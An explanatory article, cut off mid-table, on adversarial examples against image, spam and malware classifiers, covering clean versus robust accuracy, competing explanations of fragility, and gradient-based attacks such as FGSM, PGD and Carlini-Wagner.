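# Adversarial examples and adversarial queries as tests of a classifier's accuracy

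## What test accuracy promises, and what an adversarial example is

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered so that the classifier gets it wrong even though the correct label is clear. An adversarial query is an input that someone sends to a classifier to find its errors, chosen based on earlier answers or known weaknesses. Both test a classifier's accuracy, and both can give results very different from the accuracy figure its developers publish, because that figure depends on which inputs it averages over.

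### Accuracy is an average

Developers build a classifier from a training set, a large collection of inputs paired with their correct labels. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (in a neural network, its numerical weights) to bring the model's outputs as close to those labels as it can. The developers then run the trained model on a test set, made up of labelled inputs that were not used in training. The share of test inputs that the model labels correctly is its clean accuracy, where "clean" means that nobody has tampered with the inputs.

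That count is a guide to accuracy on future inputs only if all inputs, in training and in testing, come independently from the same probability distribution, an assumption Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) state in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*. The test inputs are then new to the model but have the same statistical make-up as the training inputs, and elementary statistics gives the likely difference between the test score and the accuracy over the whole population. The figure may no longer hold if the source of the inputs changes. For example, a recogniser trained on carefully curated photographs can do badly on casual phone pictures.

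Take a network that Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined. It is a WideResNet-28-10, a common design of image-recognition network, and its task is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy is 94.78%. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the network labels 9,478 of them correctly and 522 wrongly. If each image is an independent trial with success probability *p*, the standard error of the score is

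$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.9478\times 0.0522}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0022,$$

or 0.22 percentage points. The network's accuracy over the whole population of such photographs therefore very probably lies between 94.3% and 95.2%.

Salvatore and colleagues also report a robust accuracy of 0% for the same network. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that stay correctly labelled under every small change an attacker is allowed to make. For each of those 9,478 images, attack programs found a change, often too faint for a person to notice, that made the network's answer wrong.

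Sampling error cannot explain a gap of almost 95 points, and neither figure is a mistake, because they measure different things. Clean accuracy is the share of photographs that the network classifies correctly when they arrive from the usual source and nobody chooses them. Robust accuracy is the share of those photographs that the network still classifies correctly whatever an attacker does within the rules. Clean accuracy is an average that weights each possible image by how often the source produces it. The source almost never produces the altered images by itself, so they contribute almost nothing to the 94.78%. More test data would not help. A million test photographs would shrink the standard error to about 0.02 points, but the developers would know no more about images that an attacker picks.

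### The rules of an attack

Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot require that the attacker leave the input's true class unchanged. Without this limit, changing the classifier's answer would be trivial. An attacker could paint a yield symbol over a stop sign, but the classifier would then be correct to answer "yield". In vision, the requirement usually means that a human must still recognise the object. In malware detection, it means that the altered file must still run and do its harm.

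The threat model is the full statement of the rules, covering what attackers may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history and survey of the field, organises it by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label, which is harder to get. In a full-access (white-box) attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and its gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input moves the output fastest. In a query-only (black-box) attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Many cases fall in between, such as an attacker who knows the type of model, collects similar data and trains a stand-in to practise on. Biggio and Roli caution that even a query-only attacker with supposedly zero knowledge knows what task the classifier performs and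 roughly what data its makers must have used, and with an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels.

An attacker's computing power and time get less attention than they should. Cryptographers routinely bound an opponent's computing power, but attackers on classifiers are usually ranked by their access to the model, which Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot point out is a very different kind of measure. Two attackers with the same access may have time for ten attempts or ten million.

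For images, the attacker's capability is usually described by one number, the perturbation budget ε (epsilon). This is the largest change that the attacker may make to an input, measured by a stated distance. A CIFAR-10 photograph, for example, has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which software normally divides by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. The photograph is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, and the attacker's change, δ, is a list of 3,072 differences, some positive and some negative.

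The L-infinity distance is the size of the largest difference in that list, and the smaller differences don't affect it. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets every colour value move up or down by at most 8 levels out of 255, or about 3% of the range. A pixel whose red value is 120 can have any red value from 112 to 128. Its green and blue values can change by the same amount. If neither is near 0 or 255, the pixel has 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 permitted colours, all close to the original.

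The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Limiting it caps the total amount of change but lets the attacker choose where to put it. Two changes can be almost equal in L2 distance and very different in L-infinity distance. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8 levels gives an L2 distance of 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1.73, but its L-infinity distance is 1, about 32 times the budget of 8/255. A third distance, L1, is the sum of the absolute differences. According to Biggio and Roli, it leads to attacks that alter a few pixels heavily, like salt-and-pepper noise. A claim that a classifier is "robust at 8/255" is therefore incomplete unless it names the distance.

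With these pieces the two accuracies fit side by side. Write *f(x)* for the classifier's label on input *x*, and let the bracket **1**[...] equal 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. Over *n* test inputs *x*ᵢ with correct labels *y*ᵢ,

$$\text{clean}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]\qquad\qquad \text{robust}(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

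where the altered image must itself be a legal image, with every value between 0 and 1. The only new element on the right is the minimum. An input scores 1 if the label is correct under every permitted δ, and a single harmful δ among all of them brings its score to 0. Making no change at all is always among the options, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and at a budget of zero the two are equal. The average has not gone away, though. Robust accuracy takes the worst case around each test photograph, but the photographs themselves still come from the ordinary source.

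Robust accuracy can only stay level or fall as ε grows. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting the whole curve of accuracy against ε, because which of two classifiers is more accurate may depend on ε. In their hypothetical example, the classifier with better clean accuracy is less accurate under attack.

Robust accuracy is also hard to measure because it depends on the minimum over all permitted versions of each image. At 8/255, counting only whole colour levels, a single CIFAR-10 photograph has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits, so nobody can try them all. Evaluators instead run strong attack programs and count an image as robust if every program fails on it. As Salvatore and colleagues note, this gives an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. Their WideResNet's measured robust accuracy is already zero, so a better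 attack could not lower it. The uncertainty matters more for networks designed to resist attack, such as one from 2023 in the same comparison, which has a measured robust accuracy of 71.07%.

### From spam filters to a panda

Attackers were altering inputs to cause errors well before the term "adversarial example" existed. Early statistical spam filters added up evidence word by word, and spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up incriminating ones with punctuation. In 2004 Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled filtering as a game in which each alteration carries a penalty for the spammer. They showed how to compute the set of alterations with the lowest total penalty that brings a message's score below the filter's threshold. The spammer makes these alterations only if the penalty is less than the gain, since an email that no longer sells anything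 is useless to the spammer. The model assumes that the spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and asked how an attacker might learn enough about a filter to get past it.

*On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, by Wittel and Wu, reports a small experiment in which the same altered spam fooled one filter but not another. Wittel and Wu took one short advertisement for a spyware remover, which both filters could detect, and made 1,000 variants of it, each with 100 random words added from a list of common English words. SpamBayes passed 943 of the variants as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. CRM114, in a release from March 2004, caught all 1,000. When the 100 added words came from a general dictionary instead, SpamBayes passed none as legitimate, although it was unsure about 978. A single source message is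 weak evidence, and Wittel and Wu asked for a larger test, but the result already has the main features of later work, in that the choice of alteration matters more than its amount and an attack that succeeds against one classifier may fail against another.

Nonlinear classifiers share this weakness, though for some years researchers hoped it was confined to linear ones, which add up weighted features. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tried to evade a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and that their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the files. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the nonlinearity itself was protecting the detector, but their attack mostly failed because it suited linear models and was too simple for this one.

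*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; online copy 2017), by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, presented a better attack. It followed the classifier's gradient step by step towards the "harmless" side, while keeping the total change under a fixed maximum. One test case was again PDF malware, with a detector that counts keywords in the file. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing content tends to corrupt a PDF. Against a linear model that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious file through. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had no full access to the detector and used a stand-in model trained on just 100 files. It also succeeded against the nonlinear models. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because the gradient was almost flat around most malicious files, which stalled the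 search. An extra term that pulled the search towards files resembling legitimate ones got it moving again.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reached nearly the same result in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, though they were not working on a security problem. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what deep networks learn, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would switch its label. They expected visible changes to the object or the background, but the changes they found were almost invisible. They named the altered images "adversarial examples" and reported that they could produce one for every sample they tried in every network they studied. For AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two colour levels out of 255, and the network classified every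 altered photograph shown in the paper as an ostrich.

Szegedy and colleagues also compared adversarial changes with random noise. One of their networks classified handwritten digits with a test error of 1.54%. Tailored changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1, about 50% larger, caused no errors. In their illustration, accuracy was still 51% even with noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits. They concluded that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image is unlikely to hit. A randomly drawn test set would miss them for the same reason.

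Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that produces an error, whereas Biggio and colleagues fixed a maximum change and looked for the most confident error within it. This difference in method still causes confusion. Biggio and Roli argue that minimal changes are good for studying how sensitive a model is, but that a security test should use a fixed maximum, since a real attacker has no reason to stop at the first wrong answer. Robust accuracy, as defined above, also uses a fixed maximum change.

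The picture that made the subject famous came a year later, in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They used one gradient calculation, instead of a long search, to change the label that GoogLeNet, another leading network, gave to a photograph of a panda. They limited the change to any input value (the L-infinity distance) to 0.007, which on the scale of GoogLeNet's inputs is the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The limit reflects the argument that a classifier has no good reason to change its answer because of a difference too small for the image format to store.

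Adversarial changes don't have to be invisible, however. In the same paper, a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. An attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.25, a quarter of the full range from black to white, raised it to 99%. The changes to those digits are visible, but people can still read them easily.

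## Why a small change can flip the output

### Many small pushes in one direction

The simplest classifier with this weakness is a linear one. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and picks one of two classes according to the score's sign. If an attacker adds a change δ to the input *x*, the score *w·x* moves by *w·δ*. Under an L-infinity budget ε, the attacker's best choice is to push every input by the full ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each input then adds ε|*w*ᵢ| to the score, and

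$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} w\cdot\delta=\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|.$$

A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs has 3,072 inputs. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and each input can change by at most 8/255, changing one input can move the score by only 0.0003. Changing all of them together can move it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, that shift can lower the probability of "yes" from 62% to 38%.

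If the direction of each push is random instead, the 3,072 contributions are as large as before but mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The deliberately chosen change moves the score about 55 times as far, although it moves no input value any further.

The factor of 55 is the square root of 3,072. The total of *n* pushes in the same direction grows in proportion to *n*, but when the directions are random the variances add, so the typical total grows only as √*n*. The ratio between the two totals is therefore √*n*, which is 388 for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, with its 150,528 input values. These figures hold for weights of equal size. In general, the ratio is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, which falls to 1 if the classifier uses only one input. Random noise therefore understates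 the effect of an attack most when the classifier draws a little evidence from every pixel.

Goodfellow and colleagues, who proposed this explanation, also tried random noise as a defence. They trained a network on handwritten digits with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of digits when an attack could change each pixel by the same amount, hardly better than the 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise. Training on attacked digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

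Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. The success of their one-step attack, which treats the network as linear around the image, supports this argument. However, Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks which take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one do better than a single step, which they should not if the network were linear across the full range of allowed changes. A bigger gap in the linear account is that it takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why training would produce a classifier that depends on thousands of faint cues that people ignore.

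### Too few examples

A small change may flip the output because the training set was too small to get the weights right. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) work this out for artificial data with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input is a list of *d* numbers. The average input is θ for one class and −θ for the other. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, and each number in an input also has random noise of size σ. They let σ grow as the fourth root of *d*, so any single number is weak evidence of the class when *d* is large.

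A single labelled example is enough, with high probability, to learn a classifier with at most 1% error on such data. The weights are the example multiplied by its label. Averaging these products over more examples can also keep the error at 1% under attack, but the number of examples needed grows as ε²√*d*.

The linear calculation roughly explains where the √*d* comes from. Averaging *n* examples leaves an error of about σ/√*n* in each weight. On an ordinary input these errors largely cancel, but an attacker can line them up so that they shift the score by roughly ε·*d*·σ/√*n*, against a true signal of about *d*. The signal is larger only if *n* exceeds about ε²σ², which is ε²√*d*. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that with fewer than about ε²√*d*/log *d* examples, every learning algorithm has an average error under attack of almost 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

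Their experiment on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this explanation. They used adversarial training, which generates new attacks on the images throughout training and teaches the network from the attacked versions. The network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack. On test images it scored 87% without an attack and 47% with one, so the drop in performance on new images was mainly in robustness. The 47% was the best published robust accuracy in 2018. The network with 71.07% robust accuracy came five years later, and Salvatore and colleagues note that the leading methods now add synthetic training images from generative models, as one would expect if a shortage of data were limiting robustness. Architectures and training methods also changed over those years, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

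The theorem depends on the kind of data. If every input value is either −1 or +1, a classifier can first round each value to the nearer of the two, which undoes any change smaller than 1. One training example is then enough for robustness as well. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and rounding their pixels was enough to give nearly the best robustness then known against changes of up to 0.1. Success on digits is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on photographs.

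### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the changes that fool one network are of considerable use for classifying real images. They would be of no use for this if fragile weights were only estimation errors.

They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

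$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful non-robust feature helps predict the class on ordinary inputs, but a small adversarial change to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favor the shape of an ear over a faint texture that predicts the class equally well.

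In the key experiment, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class at random for each CIFAR-10 training image. They altered each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it the new class, then changed its label to match, so a person might see a dog labeled "ship". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on normal photographs with their true labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original images.

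With random labels, the attack may also add traces of the features that people use, and the network could learn from those. A second version rules this out by always moving each class to the same wrong class. For instance, every dog becomes a "frog", so a network that learned from the visible dog would call test dogs frogs. The fresh network still classified 43.7% of test images correctly, so it had learned the faint patterns even though the obvious ones favored the wrong label. This also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, if both have learned the same patterns from similar data.

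Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works like this, and some clearly do not. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the two experiments and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. They then rebuilt both training sets with an attack, first proposed by Preetum Nakkiran, that fools one network while a group of networks with the same design still answers correctly. New networks trained on these sets scored 11.3% and 7.8%, roughly what guessing gives. Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts like those used in training returned 86% of the bugs to the correct label, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one.

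How common the bugs are depends on the budget. Crawford and colleagues measured how far each successful change also moved the other networks' outputs, as a fraction of the usual gap between two natural images of the classes concerned. They counted a change as a bug if this fraction was under a tenth. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of the successful changes were bugs at a budget of 3/255, and 0.2% were at the usual budget of 8/255. So at the usual budget, nearly all the successful attacks they examined changed patterns that other networks use too. This doesn't mean that removing those patterns would leave the network safe, because the attack was free to use either bugs or shared patterns.

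Ilyas and colleagues tried removing them. They rebuilt each training image so that it kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on the rebuilt images then produced some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' replication the gain is real but runs out quickly:

| Network (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 3/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
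|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary training on rebuilt images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Researchers disagree about the reason for the shortfall. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful and, according to Crawford and colleagues, holds that robust features alone don't make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues' own measurements suggest a simpler reason, which is that the network trained on rebuilt images picked up non-robust features again from images that were supposed to lack them. At 8/255, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on that network were bugs.

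### Features that share neurons

A newer group of explanations looks at how a network stores its features. Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions (roughly, neurons), which is possible only if the features' directions overlap. Suppose feature *i* has direction **v**ᵢ, of length 1, and strength *a*ᵢ. When the network reads feature *j* from the layer's activity **h**, it gets

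$$\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{h}=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. In a natural image, few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. But an attacker can change many features slightly, each in the direction that helps the attack, and the interference adds up as the small pixel changes did in the linear classifier.

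Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task whose correct answer they could recompute after any change to the input. Each input holds evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each limit on the size of the change produced no adversarial examples, because every change that flipped the output also changed the correct answer. With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those the interference formula predicts (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). The share of attacks that also worked on a second network rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training data forced the two networks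 into the same arrangement of features.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlap between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, even though the attacks in that sample still succeeded. The two-dimensional layer also reduced clean accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. Strong regularisation, which pushes the weights towards zero, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

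Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the stronger possibility that superposition is the main cause. In toy networks that store up to 100 features in 20 hidden units, they found that more superposition generally made the network easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. The arrangement of features also mattered, as vulnerability dropped sharply when features lined up in opposite pairs. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they had no way to change superposition and see whether robustness followed, so they tested only the effect of robustness on superposition. Nobody has a direct measure of superposition in a real network, so they trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a small number of active features. The autoencoders reconstructed the layers of robust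 networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

### How much of image space a network accepts

Another family of explanations starts from the geometry of high-dimensional space. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and that a classifier errs only on a cap covering 1% of the surface. In so many dimensions nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator. A typical point is about 0.04 from the cap, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Almost every input is thus very near an error, even though errors are rare. (A similar argument links a classifier's error rate in random noise to its distance from the nearest error.)

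Photographs do not fill a sphere evenly, however, and dimension by itself cannot explain why some CIFAR-10 networks have a robust accuracy of 0% and others of about 70%, since all of them take the same 3,072 inputs. Salvatore and colleagues therefore look at a dimension that can differ from network to network. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class *c* as the set of all images that it assigns to *c* with more than 90% confidence:

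$$\text{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}.$$

To sample this set, they start from an image of pure noise, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and follow the gradient towards higher confidence in the class, stopping once it passes 90%. They do this up to a million times and measure how the resulting images are spread. Their main measure is the participation ratio. If λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the *j*-th principal direction,

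$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if all the variation runs along one direction and *k* if it divides equally among *k* directions.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for the WideResNet with 0% robust accuracy, and about 10 for natural CIFAR-10 images of a single class. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues infer that the network classifies as cats, with high confidence, a vast number of images that no person would call cats, and that these images fill so much of image space that a photograph of anything else lies close to them.

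Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, although the paper describes this trend from a plot and gives no correlation coefficient. The most robust networks had ratios of about 250, still far above those of natural images. The ratio also varied widely between classes. In the network with 71.07% robust accuracy, it was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and some samples for these classes were recognisable animals. For the fragile network, every sample looked like noise. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also had lower participation ratios when they were more robust.

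The participation ratio of 3,060 is less informative than it looks, because the search starts from uniform noise. This noise has equal variance in all 3,072 directions, so its own participation ratio is 3,072, and an estimate from a million samples would be about 3,063. A tiny change is enough to make a fragile network confident, so the search stops close to its starting point and the final images are spread much like the noise. Starting from natural photographs would probably give a value close to 10 for the same network and the same set, because such small changes barely affect how photographs are spread.

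Strictly, the set of images that a network classifies with more than 90% confidence has dimension 3,072 for each of these networks, because a small enough change to such an image, in any direction, leaves the confidence above 90%. The same is true of people, who still recognise a cat through a little static. The comparison with natural images is therefore unfair, because it compares every image a network would accept with only the photographs that exist. A fair comparison would use every image a person would accept.

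Salvatore and colleagues controlled for the starting point by restarting the search from natural images of other classes. The distances to the "truck" set were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two were strongly correlated across networks. This supports their claim about distance, but they give no dimensions for these runs. In another control, they searched for images that CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, would match to a string of gibberish. The participation ratio was above 135,000 out of 150,528, the same as for "a photo of a bedroom". The control can't distinguish between two possible explanations, that CLIP's representation of a bedroom has as little content as its representation of gibberish, or that the starting noise dominates both measurements.

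The trend across the 18 networks has a related problem. A robust network needs larger changes by definition, so the search has to move further from the noise. The dimension and the distance both come from these searches, so some of the correlation may be an artifact of how they are measured. Probably not all of it is, because a longer search need not end in a narrower range of images, let alone in recognisable deer. But none of the 18 networks was trained to have a low dimension, and adversarial training could produce both the robustness and the narrower range. A direct test would be to lower the dimension by some other means and check whether robust accuracy rises.

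Their theoretical argument for a causal link is a toy model that treats the set as a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid. As *d* grows to 3,072, the average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50. This result depends on the ellipsoid's size, which they matched to the estimated volume of the fragile network's set. By their formula, the squared distance to a very small ellipsoid stays at about 512 whatever its dimension. Even a squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, while a budget of 8/255 per value allows at most 1.74. The model gives a reason to expect the trend but doesn't explain how attacks as small as the real ones succeed.

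### Which explanations can hold together

The linear calculation is compatible with all the other explanations. It describes what happens when many small effects line up, whether they are errors in the weights, faint but predictive textures, or interference between stored features. Crawford and colleagues found both non-robust features and adversarial bugs in one network, so those two can also coexist. Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features alone would not explain why the whole accepted set narrows in robust networks. But a network that ignores faint patterns needs larger and more visible changes before it becomes confident, so its accepted set should narrow somewhat even if non-robust features are the whole explanation.

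Researchers disagree about whether more data would be enough to make a classifier robust. In Schmidt and colleagues' artificial data, simple averaging becomes robust once there are enough examples. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about photographs, the faint patterns do predict the class, and a network trained for accuracy alone will keep using them no matter how many photographs it is trained on. More data would then help only together with a training method that penalises the use of those patterns, such as adversarial training. The two results are compatible if we read Schmidt and colleagues' theorem as describing how much data robust training needs, but they conflict if we read it as explaining why ordinary networks fail.

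The two accounts also disagree about where the fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the data, so a network with room to store every feature separately would still be easy to fool. Under the strong version of the superposition account, that network should be robust. Stevinson and colleagues' toy task can't settle this because its data contain no pattern that is both predictive and fragile. Without interference, an input change can flip the network's answer only if it also changes the correct answer. A test that could settle it would need natural images and a network without superposition, which nobody yet knows how to build.

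## Attacks that use the model's gradients, and the scores they yield

An attacker who can read a network's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel value of an image would affect the output. The attacker usually uses this to search for changes to the image that raise the cross-entropy loss, *L* = −log *p*ᵧ, where *p*ᵧ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class *y*. The loss is near zero when the network is confidently right, and it grows as *p*ᵧ falls. Training lowers the same loss by changing the weights.

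### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, calculates the gradient once and moves every input value by the full budget:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

This attack takes the best possible attack on a linear classifier and replaces the weights with the gradient. On a deep network, it is often weaker than the best possible attack, because the gradient at the original image may poorly predict the loss at the edge of the perturbation budget.

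Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Madry and colleagues popularised it in 2018, and Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, describe it and its variants as almost the universal benchmark for robustness. It starts from a random point within the budget and then repeats one update:

$$x_0=x+u,\quad u_i\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon,\epsilon)\qquad\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big).$$

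Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit.

Take a pixel whose red value is 120, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. The value must stay between 112 and 128. Suppose the random start adds 5:

| Step | Value before | Direction that raises the loss | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | up | 127 | 127 |
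| 2 | 127 | up | 129 | 128 |
| 3 | 128 | up | 130 | 128 |
| 4 | 128 | down | 126 | 126 |
| 5 | 126 | down | 124 | 124 |

The direction reverses at step 4 although this value has not moved since step 2. Its effect depends on the image's other 3,071 values, which may have moved. If the gradient at the original image also pointed up, the one-step method would have set the value to 128 and left it there. With PGD it can still reach 112, but that takes six more steps, so an attack with too few steps may stop before it finds an adversarial example.

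The random start makes it useful to repeat a failed attack. Without it, every run would follow the same path from the original image and give the same result.

Projecting after every step, instead of once at the end, lets later steps compensate for what the limits remove. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured this for attacks with an L1 budget and an added cap on the change to any single value. Enforcing the cap during the search preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping the finished result.

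PGD's fixed step size is a weakness, since large steps overshoot and small ones are slow. Auto-PGD, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best image found so far.

### Aiming at the gap between classes

An attack can raise the loss without causing an error. Liu and colleagues give a ten-class example in which two attacks change the same image within a budget of 8/255. The first lowers the probability of the correct class to 30.25%, but the next most likely class has only 20.24%, so the image is still classified correctly. The second leaves the correct class at 34.74% but raises a wrong class to 57.45%, so the image is misclassified. The loss is 1.196 in the first case and 1.057 in the second, so an attack that keeps the image with the higher loss would keep the one that is still classified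 correctly.

The attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017 avoids this by working with the gap between classes. It uses the network's raw scores *Z*, the numbers that the network converts into probabilities. In the version that accepts any wrong label, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(Z_y(x+\delta)-\max_{i\ne y}Z_i(x+\delta),\;-\kappa\Big).$$

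The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive as long as the correct class leads, and it stops falling once a wrong class is ahead by κ. In Liu and colleagues' example, the correct class leads by 0.402 after the first attack and trails by 0.503 after the second, so the second attack, which worked, scores better on this measure.

The constant *c* sets how much weight the attack gives to causing an error relative to keeping the change small. If *c* is too low, the change is too small to cause an error, and if it is too high, the attack succeeds with a larger change than it needed. The attacker repeats the search with different values of *c* to find the lowest one that works. Evaluators who only need a result at a fixed budget often drop the first term and use the second as the loss in PGD.

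### The smallest change that works

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest successful change, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. Newer attacks of this kind do so without a separate search over *c*. For example, the fast minimum-norm attack follows the gradient within a size limit that it tightens after each success and loosens after each failure.

Such an attack returns a distance *d* for each image, the size of the smallest harmful change it found. From these distances an evaluator can read the measured robust accuracy at any budget:

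$$\rho(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i)>\epsilon\big].$$

Suppose an attack searches for the smallest change that makes a classifier wrong on each of five images, and finds changes of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 14 colour levels, where 0 means the classifier was already wrong. Its clean accuracy is 80%. Its robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 4 levels, 40% at 8 and 20% at 12. A fixed-budget attack would need a separate run for each of these three budgets. The true smallest change may be smaller than the one the attack found, so each robust accuracy is an upper bound.

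### AutoAttack

Different attacks fail on different images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes the following results for a WideResNet-34-10 with adversarial training and an added defensive component, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 86.36% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 60.44% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 52.70% |
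| PGD, 100 steps | 51.07% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 30 steps | 52.22% |
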